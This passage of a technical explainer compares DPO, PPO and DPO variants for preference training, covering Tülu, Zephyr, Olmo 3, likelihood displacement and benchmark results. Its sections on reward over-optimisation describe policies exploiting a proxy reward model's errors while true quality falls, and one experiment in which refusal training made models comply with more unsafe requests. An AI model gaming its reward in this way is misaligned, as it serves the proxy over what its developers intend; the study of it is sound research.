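| 7 billion | 6.30 → 6.27 | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13 billion | 6.70 → 7.00 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70 billion | 7.49 → 7.89 | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

The seven tests include AlpacaEval and TydiQA but not MT-Bench. The largest model had the best MT-Bench score of any open model at the time, but its average over the seven tests fell. Without TydiQA, that average would have risen from 77.2 to 78.2. Ivison and colleagues attribute the lower TydiQA score to training data that was mostly English, and suggest adding other languages to both training stages.

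The AlpacaEval gains are large at every size, but they may be partly due to longer answers. DPO made the answers of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, about 40% longer, and GPT-4 as a judge tends to score longer answers higher. The same model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding changed by less than 3 points in either direction, so DPO mainly changed how it answered open-ended questions.

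### The debate of late 2023

Tülu 2 showed that DPO could train a large model, and an argument followed about whether language models needed reinforcement learning at all. Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF, objected that DPO gives a model no way to explore and no reward to learn from. DPO's inventors defended it and posted new experiments, mostly on Twitter. Lambert described the exchange in December in his newsletter, under the title *Do we need RL for RLHF?*

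Results from two new models seemed to support reinforcement learning. One was Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained a reward model on a new dataset of rankings, then optimised Starling against it using an alternative to PPO. Starling scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, and according to Lambert only GPT-4 had done better. The developers had also tried DPO and found no significant improvement.

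This test was preliminary, and the choice of starting model complicates the result. Starling began from OpenChat 3.5, whose developers had already trained it offline on data of varying quality. Starling's developers suggested that a second round of offline training may therefore have added little. They expected future developers to build a strong starting model with DPO or a similar method, then improve it with a reward model and online training.

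The other was NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer, a dataset of 37,000 responses with human ratings. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO and with DPO on the same public preference data, as baselines for SteerLM. The starting model scored 6.29 on MT-Bench. PPO raised the score to 7.21 and DPO to 6.94, or 6.98 when DPO used a different dataset.

Lambert objected that the DPO runs used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 18 times Zephyr's. That is a serious weakness, because Ivison and colleagues strongly favoured low rates. The gap is also modest for a benchmark of 80 questions, and the human evaluation did not include the DPO models. The result is some evidence for PPO, but it may only show that these DPO runs were badly tuned.

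SteerLM itself scored 7.54, higher than either baseline. It uses a separate network to rate responses for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, then fine-tunes the policy to write responses that match given ratings. Lambert's lecture slides group SteerLM with models whose results favour reinforcement learning, but the method uses a learned scorer without reinforcement learning. Developers can decide separately whether to keep a scorer and whether to train the policy with reinforcement learning, but participants in the debate tended to treat these as one choice.

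Lambert concluded that nobody yet knew which method was better. He credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and settings rather than to the loss function, and thought it was partly chance that the models that succeeded had used DPO. He co-authored both models' papers, so he had no obvious reason to play down DPO's role. Researchers later compared DPO and PPO more carefully.

### Did attention leave reward modelling?

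Lambert's accounts of the period suggest that people changed how they trained policies, while work on reward models continued and then grew. The best test of whether open-source developers lost interest in reward models would be a count of papers, datasets and released models by year, but Lambert describes what he saw and doesn't include one.

Some evidence supports the idea that open-source developers neglected explicit reward models. In March 2024, Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. A few months later, in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert wrote that it had filled an "entirely empty" niche. By then TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, offered seven loss functions for DPO and its variants. Lambert also considered his group's new PPO models perhaps the first competitive open ones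 since StableVicuna.

Within months, RewardBench had results for about 100 models. Not all of these are explicit reward models, because the leaderboard also accepts DPO policies and general-purpose language models acting as judges. The best accuracy had passed 90%, whereas most of the top models at launch had scored between 60% and 70%. Apple, Google, Databricks, NVIDIA and Cohere were among the companies that confirmed using the benchmark.

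Other projects also built reward models or supplied data for training them. The organisers of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, launched a public competition in 2024 to predict those votes, with 55,000 conversations as training data. NVIDIA followed HelpSteer with *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset made specifically for training reward models. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the best-known DPO models, also came with its own reward model.

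### Where developers use DPO now

In Zephyr and Tülu 2, DPO was the last stage of training. In more recent open models it is often a middle stage, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores each response, for example by running tests on code or checking a final answer. Starling's developers had expected a similar sequence, but with a reward model in the later stage, where recent models often use a program.

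*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute, follows this order at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, then RLVR. The team also released an 8-billion-parameter reward model alongside the policies. Four models from 2025 use DPO in different ways, which Lambert summarises in his 2026 lecture:

| Model | Developer and date | What DPO does |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face, July 2025 | Improves the model's written reasoning after supervised fine-tuning |
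| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute, November 2025 | Improves the model's written reasoning after supervised fine-tuning |
| LFM2 | Liquid AI, November 2025 | Trains on partly refreshed data before a final RLVR stage |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA, December 2025 | Forms one offline stage together with a second loss, binary classifier optimisation |

Two of these recipes change the original method noticeably. Liquid AI adjusts the loss for the length of each response and uses "semi-online" data, meaning that it generates new responses periodically rather than at every step. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA scores the data with a generative reward model (a language model trained to judge responses) before DPO begins.

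Olmo 3 relies on delta learning, which holds that the gap in quality between the two responses in a preference pair matters more than the quality of the better one (Geng and Lambert, 2026, *Research in the Wild*). Developers had previously assumed that the chosen responses should be as good as possible. The recipe for Tülu 3 drew responses from a pool of 22 mostly strong models and had GPT-4o judge them.

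The main example uses an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that solved 76.0% of a set of grade-school maths problems. The training data came from two smaller Llama models, which scored 75.7% and 44.4%. Fine-tuning on the stronger Llama model's responses lowered the Tülu model's score to 70.3%, and fine-tuning on the weaker one's lowered it to 46.4%. DPO, with the stronger Llama model's responses as the chosen ones and the weaker one's as the rejected ones, raised the score to 81.5%.

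The Tülu model outperformed both models that supplied its data. This is probably because fine-tuning pulls a model towards the level of its examples, while DPO trains it on the contrast between two responses. That contrast can move the model towards better answers even if neither response is better than what it already writes. Zephyr's decline after extra fine-tuning on good responses is consistent with this explanation. The Tülu result covers one model and one kind of task, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

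Delta learning can also work without a person or model comparing the responses. In the simplest version, the developer labels a response from a 3-billion-parameter model as chosen and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family as rejected. This assumes that the larger model usually writes the better answer, so some pairs will be labelled wrongly.

For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute combined this idea with judging. Some pairs contained one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. For others, a judge scored responses from a pool of models that deliberately included weak ones, and the team used the worst response as the rejected one. Geng and Lambert say SmolLM3's developers arrived at a similar arrangement.

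The team also had problems with a length-related bias and with some trained models introducing themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. The better model after supervised fine-tuning was not always the better one after DPO, so the team could not choose a starting point for DPO by its test scores.

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks it works well when the training data comes from many different teacher models, as with Olmo, and may add less in a cleaner recipe. He says most laboratories have the engineers to use other methods with higher peak performance. These are his opinions, not measured results. He has worked on several of the best-known open models trained with DPO, but his knowledge of closed laboratories comes largely from private conversations.

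## What goes wrong when a policy is trained on fixed preference pairs?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely.

With β at 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one give a DPO loss of 0.474. If training instead produces log-ratios of −5 and −15, the margin grows from 5 to 10 and the loss falls to 0.313. The second policy is therefore better by DPO's objective, even though it gives the chosen response less than 1% of the probability that the reference model gave it, because exp(−5) is about 0.007.

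The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose together must go to other responses. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen and rejected responses 40% each, and a third response 20%. With log-ratios of −5 and −15, the chosen response keeps 0.27%, the rejected one almost nothing, and the third response gets 99.7%. Nobody has compared the third response with any other, and its probability does not appear in the loss, so this can happen whether the response is excellent or terrible.

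Any particular long response already has a tiny probability, so a further fall does little harm in itself in practice. The harm depends on which kinds of response become more likely.

### Which pairs cause the displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and traced where the probability goes. They began with a simple task in which each prompt gives a statement and the model responds with one token to indicate whether it agrees. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts.

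| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

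The displacement in the first row is harmless because the model's answer still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement catastrophic.

A model stores a vector for every token and scores each token by taking the inner product of its vector with the network's internal state. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, their vectors mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

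Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the vectors be (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving the internal state by that amount changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" by a wider margin, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. (A real update also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.)

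For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. It adds up the network's internal states over all the tokens of each response, giving one vector for the chosen response, S_w, and one for the rejected response, S_l:

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The researchers tested the score on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr, by training models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. In every model, the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the low-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits separating the two texts, which had been suggested earlier as a measure, did not predict displacement.

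### A model trained to refuse that refused less

The same researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge model marked each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it counted as the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

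The models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Preferring one refusal to another is like preferring "No" to "Never", but with longer responses. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another very similar one, and probability shifted to answers that complied.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Keeping more than about 15% brought the problem back. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

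The experiment used small models and a narrow set of prompts, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a broad training mix. But it shows that sampling pairs from the model itself does not prevent the drop. Sampling pairs this way may even increase the risk, since two responses from one model to the same prompt are often alike. Pairing a strong model's response with a weak one's, as in delta learning, probably gives more contrast, though Razin and colleagues did not test this.

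### Displacement is often harmless

The probability of the chosen responses can fall during training without anything having gone wrong. Rafailov and colleagues explain why in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble samples from it. Over such samples, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's equals −KL(reference ‖ policy), whereas the usual penalty uses KL(policy ‖ reference). This average starts at zero and can only become negative as the policy changes, so some fall is expected whenever training changes the policy.

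In their experiments, responses improved at first even as the chosen responses lost probability, and got worse only after that probability had fallen past a certain point. Razin and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has worked well there. Displacement is most dangerous where a small change turns a good answer into a bad one, as with refusals.

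Researchers have not settled how much displacement matters. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) states that DPO improves a model's output despite it, while *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue.

### Over-optimisation with a reward model

While displacement concerns the probabilities of particular responses, over-optimisation concerns their overall quality. Researchers first measured over-optimisation in two-stage RLHF. Measuring it with human judgements would have required an enormous number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of human labellers.

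Their "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold score. The gold score was not used to optimise the policy, so it could stand for true quality.

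The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each proxy:

Best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The term a · d is the initial gain, and the term with b is the damage from the proxy's errors. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, which is twice the distance but four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for N up to 1,000, then checked its prediction at N = 60,000.

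Larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold scores at any given divergence than policies trained without one. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence. This complicates the usual account of the penalty, though they warn that the result could depend heavily on their PPO settings.

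They found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fit closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%.

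Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. If data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about 11%. Allowing more divergence than the data supports adds no gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues prove their upper limit for any policy that learns from M comparisons, with or without a reward model, so in principle it covers DPO. However, the proof assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, whereas real models generalise between similar responses. The experiments also did not include DPO.

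### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no proxy score that could rise while quality falls, so Rafailov and colleagues checked whether quality itself rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

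They tested three losses: DPO, IPO (described below) and SLiC, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is wide enough. All three produced a hump-shaped curve. Runs with a low β, which let the policy move far, often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, and the largest was less prone to it. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit these curves, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score, although a simple quadratic in d fit about equally well.

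Removing the reward model therefore does not remove over-optimisation, but it does change the cause. In two-stage RLHF, a separate reward model scores unfamiliar responses wrongly. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities are the scores, so an error about such responses directly changes how often the policy writes them.

The pairs do little to prevent such errors, because they cover a tiny fraction of possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case with three responses, where two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is lowest whenever the policy treats those two equally, so the policy can give them 50% each or put nearly all its probability on the third response, which nobody has judged. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference in a toy problem, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside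 the data.

Developers can't easily tell when to stop training. In the summarisation runs, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the quality of the summaries. Penalising long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

Refreshing the preference pairs may only delay the decline. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, generating and scoring new responses after each round. Results peaked in the second round and fell in the third. But they had deliberately reversed 10% of the labels, and that noise may have caused some of the decline.

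### IPO puts a target on the margin

Researchers have proposed many changes to the DPO loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by the data they use, the learning set-up, the constraint on the policy and the model properties they try to correct. Four variants are especially well known.

IPO, or identity preference optimisation, addresses the fact that the DPO loss never reaches zero. If the data always favours the same response in a pair, widening the margin always lowers the loss, however wide the margin already is. The push weakens but never stops, so β does not reliably keep the policy near the reference model. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

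loss = ( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target margin is 5. The pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 meets it exactly, so its loss is 0. The pair with −5 and −15 overshoots by 5 and has a loss of 25, so IPO would narrow the gap between its log-ratios.

In the summarisation experiments, IPO moved less far from the reference model than DPO at the same β and over-optimised less. The largest model showed little or no decline. But IPO's loss still depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −5 and −10 also give a loss of 0. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO.

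### SimPO drops the reference model

SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, addresses the cost of the reference model. Simply deleting the reference model from DPO would create a new problem. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 200-token response usually has a much lower total than a 100-token one, whatever its quality. SimPO divides by the number of tokens, written |y|, and asks for a minimum margin γ:

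loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

Without a reference model to anchor the policy, the developer saves memory but has to tune β and γ together. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested γ on pairs that were hard to tell apart, and found that raising it from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. On pairs with a large difference, and with a higher β, changing γ had hardly any effect. The drop to 3.2% is hard to dismiss, even though Fan and colleagues had a reason to look for this sensitivity, which they use to argue for their own variant.

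### KTO works without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, not a pair. It can therefore use the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that many products collect on single answers, which DPO cannot use directly. KTO compares a response's implicit reward with a baseline, which is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the reward above the baseline for good responses and below it for bad ones.

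KTO's main advantage is therefore the kind of data it can use. When developers already have preference pairs, the results below are mixed on whether it improves on DPO.

### ORPO merges two stages

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, addresses the need for a separate round of supervised fine-tuning before DPO. It adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to a preference term, with λ as the weight between them:

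loss = −log π(y_w | x) − λ · log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) )

The odds of a response are its probability divided by 1 minus that probability. ORPO needs no reference model. The first term of its loss also counteracts displacement, because that term rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely.

ORPO combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, which seems to reduce quality somewhat. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, split ORPO into separate stages and added a β parameter to the preference term. They concluded that both changes were essential for ORPO to perform at its best.

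### Later attempts to stop displacement

Several newer losses target displacement. DPO-Positive penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability, by an amount that depends on the pair's current probabilities. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* adds a term that conserves the total probability of the two responses, on the theory that displacement arises because DPO does not normalise the implicit reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the divergence from which the loss is derived.

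### Do the variants beat well-tuned DPO?

A paper that introduces a variant of DPO usually reports that it beats DPO. These comparisons are hard to trust because the models, data and amount of tuning differ from paper to paper. Two studies compare many variants under the same conditions.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with seven other losses, including IPO, SimPO and ORPO. They gave every method the same fine-tuned starting model, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. After tuning, each of the other losses performed about as well as DPO or worse. Losses that compare the two responses with each other, as DPO does, did better than losses that push each one up or down separately, and this distinction mattered more than the other differences between the losses.

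Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on grade-school maths problems, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% of answers correct to DPO's 49.8%. A smaller set of runs covered several model sizes:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
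|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO went from worst to best as model size increased. IPO and KTO were slightly ahead of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and slightly behind it at 7 billion. A ranking from one model size may therefore not hold at another.

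The SimPO figures need particular caution. Li's main runs used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. To meet that margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected response's by 5, which makes a typical token of the chosen response about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected response. Fan and colleagues used β values of 2 and 10. Li's result for small models may reflect these settings more than SimPO itself.

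Li's study is also a single-author preprint, and most of the 7-billion-parameter results come from one run each. Still, its main finding agrees with that of Gorbatovski and colleagues, who tuned each method much more carefully. A developer with a working DPO set-up would probably gain more from better pairs, or from tuning β and the learning rate, than from a new loss. In Li's experiments, changing the loss typically moved accuracy by about 1 percentage point, while switching from fixed pairs to online reinforcement learning moved it by about 9 points, though this larger gap disappeared on a set of harder maths problems.

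## Does reinforcement learning against a reward model beat DPO in experiments?

PPO usually beat DPO in the best-known controlled comparisons, which date from 2024. Its average lead was under one point on a broad set of benchmarks, but much larger on competition programming problems.

Switching from DPO to PPO changes three things. DPO trains with a classification loss on pairs of responses, while PPO updates on single scored responses. PPO's responses come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. A reward model scores them, whereas DPO uses only the labels in the dataset. If PPO performs better, the reward model may be the reason, but so may training on the policy's own responses.

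Four studies separate these changes to different degrees. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two complete methods. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss fixed. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also kept the scorer fixed in its tests of fresh responses.

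| Comparison | Loss | Responses | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Differs | Differ | Only PPO has one, fitted to the same labels |
| Xu and colleagues, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO | Differs | Both from the model, but PPO refreshes them more often | Both have one |
| Tang and colleagues, online and offline | Same | Differ | Only online training has one, fitted to the same labels |
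| Tajwar and colleagues, fresh and stale samples | Same | Differ only in age | Same |

### The same labels for both methods

Ivison and colleagues started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model after supervised fine-tuning, which averaged 56.8 on their 11 benchmarks. They took at most 60,908 examples from each of five preference datasets and trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO on each dataset. The PPO runs used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs, so PPO had no extra labels, though it trained on new responses.

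| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 (user votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's human labels) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five, by 0.7 points on average. The difference was statistically significant but close to the size of the noise. One PPO run scores 62.2 in this comparison, and the paper elsewhere reports 61.7 for a run with the same set-up.

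Unequal tuning does not obviously explain the difference. The researchers tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and chose the learning rate used for Zephyr. For PPO, they tried four values of β and several batch arrangements.

The gap between PPO and DPO was larger on some skills than on average. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. Some of these averages depend heavily on one dataset. Training on Chatbot Arena votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly ahead on safety. Most of the reasoning gain came from the Nectar dataset. Ivison and colleagues found that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on maths and reasoning problems, which may explain their higher scores there.

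The researchers repeated the comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. DPO averaged 64.1. PPO averaged 64.9 with a reward model of the same size as the policy and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A third PPO run, with extra maths and coding prompts, averaged 58.9. PPO scored higher than DPO in two of its three runs, although DPO is described in the paper's text as doing better than PPO on Llama 3. Lambert, a co-author, wrote in Interconnects that the group had less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2.

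He had also heard, in off-the-record conversations, that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". Nobody had told him which benchmarks that figure referred to, so it is hard to compare with the measured 0.7 points.

### Better data brought a larger gain than PPO

Ivison and colleagues ranked four choices by how much they affected the results: first the preference data, then the algorithm, then the reward model, and last the prompts used in PPO. The 13-billion-parameter runs show the sizes:

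| Training | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with more maths and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

DPO's average score also depended on the dataset, ranging across the 14 tested from 51.5, well below the starting model's, to 61.0. The labels seemed to matter more than the quality of the responses. Training only on UltraFeedback responses from strong, middling or weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. This fits delta learning, the idea behind Olmo 3's preference data.

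Which change helps most depends on where a developer starts. Someone who already trains on UltraFeedback has the 2.9-point gain, so PPO may be the largest improvement left.

Better reward models helped PPO surprisingly little. In best-of-16 sampling on the benchmarks that need long answers, choosing with the 13-billion-parameter reward model raised the average by 5.8 points, and choosing with the 70-billion-parameter one raised it by 10.3. After PPO training, the larger model's advantage over the smaller one shrank to 0.6 points, mostly from grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Another reward model, trained on about four times as much data, scored 79.8 against the original's 61.0 on RewardBench, which tests how accurately reward models rank responses. The policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly lower than with the original.

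Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test. PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on the maths benchmark from 46% to 62% when it used unlabelled prompts from the benchmark's training set. With weaker reward models, PPO did not benefit from prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, and with the smallest one, maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts.

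### Fresh responses with the loss held fixed

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether the source of the responses alone could explain the gap. They used the IPO loss throughout because it works equally well on fixed pairs and new ones.

The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model, which predicts the winner of a pair of responses, and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline runs trained a policy directly on those labels. For the online runs, they fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same labels. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to a prompt, the smaller model selected the preferred one, and the IPO loss updated the policy. The gold model then evaluated all the policies against a fixed opponent.

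For a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was wide for summarisation and helpfulness, and narrower for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning probably favoured the offline policies, because the researchers varied their learning rate, regularisation and training length, but used the same settings for all the online runs, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

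The result is puzzling because the small preference model was trained only on the same labels as the offline policy. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations.

To test whether the online policy did better simply because it saw a wider variety of responses, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, but training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses a policy trains on can be slightly out of date.

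Another possibility was that the fixed responses were too poor. But training offline on much better pairs, written by the final online policy, barely improved the policy beyond its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the initial model, so data close to what the policy already wrote helped more than better responses did.

When the researchers changed the loss and simply fine-tuned on the better response of each pair, online training still outperformed offline training on most tasks, though not on Chatbot Arena. The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

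These were older T5 models, and the researchers measured performance on prompts from the training data. Only the online runs had a learned scorer. The experiment shows that fresh responses labelled by a model can be more useful than the original labels alone. It didn't test fresh responses without a scorer, which would require people to label new pairs throughout training.

### When fresh responses make a difference

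Tajwar and colleagues isolated the effect of the responses' age more strictly. They kept the algorithm and the reward model the same, updated the policy on 64 responses at a time, and varied how many responses they sampled at once. If they sample 256 at once, the fourth update uses responses from a policy that is three updates old.

They chose rewards based only on length, so that the true score was always known:

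- When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher samples made PPO learn faster and reach a better true score.
- When the reward favoured responses of average length, the age of the samples hardly mattered.
- When the aim was again short responses, but most of the preference data had lengths unlike the starting model's, fresh samples gave an even larger advantage.

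In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions, using a separate reward model in place of human preferences. Fresher samples gave higher scores with both algorithms they tried.

Fixed pairs should therefore work well when the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. If good responses are rare, the policy has to change a lot to produce them, and old samples become a poor guide. This could explain why PPO's advantage varies so much between tasks, although three experiments on response length are limited evidence for such a general rule.

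Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad responses, as DPO does, had a benefit separate from that of fresh sampling, which suggests combining the two.

### DPO with new responses

Online and iterative DPO keep the DPO loss but replace the fixed dataset. They repeat four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a program decides which response is better.
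3. The developer updates the policy on these new pairs with the DPO loss.
4. The updated policy writes the next set of responses, and the process starts again.

Online DPO generates new responses at every step or nearly every step. Iterative DPO generates them in a few large rounds, and the "semi-online" data used to train LFM2 falls between the two. Some developers also replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. The loss then limits how far the policy moves within a round, but not how far it moves from the original model over all rounds.

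Either version avoids PPO's value function. In iterative DPO, the scorer can also score all the responses before each round of training begins, so it need not share memory with the policy. But these methods reintroduce a scorer and the risk of over-optimising against its mistakes. If the gain comes from a reward model labelling new responses, it is hardly evidence that developers can do without one.

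Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO therefore closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO on this measure.

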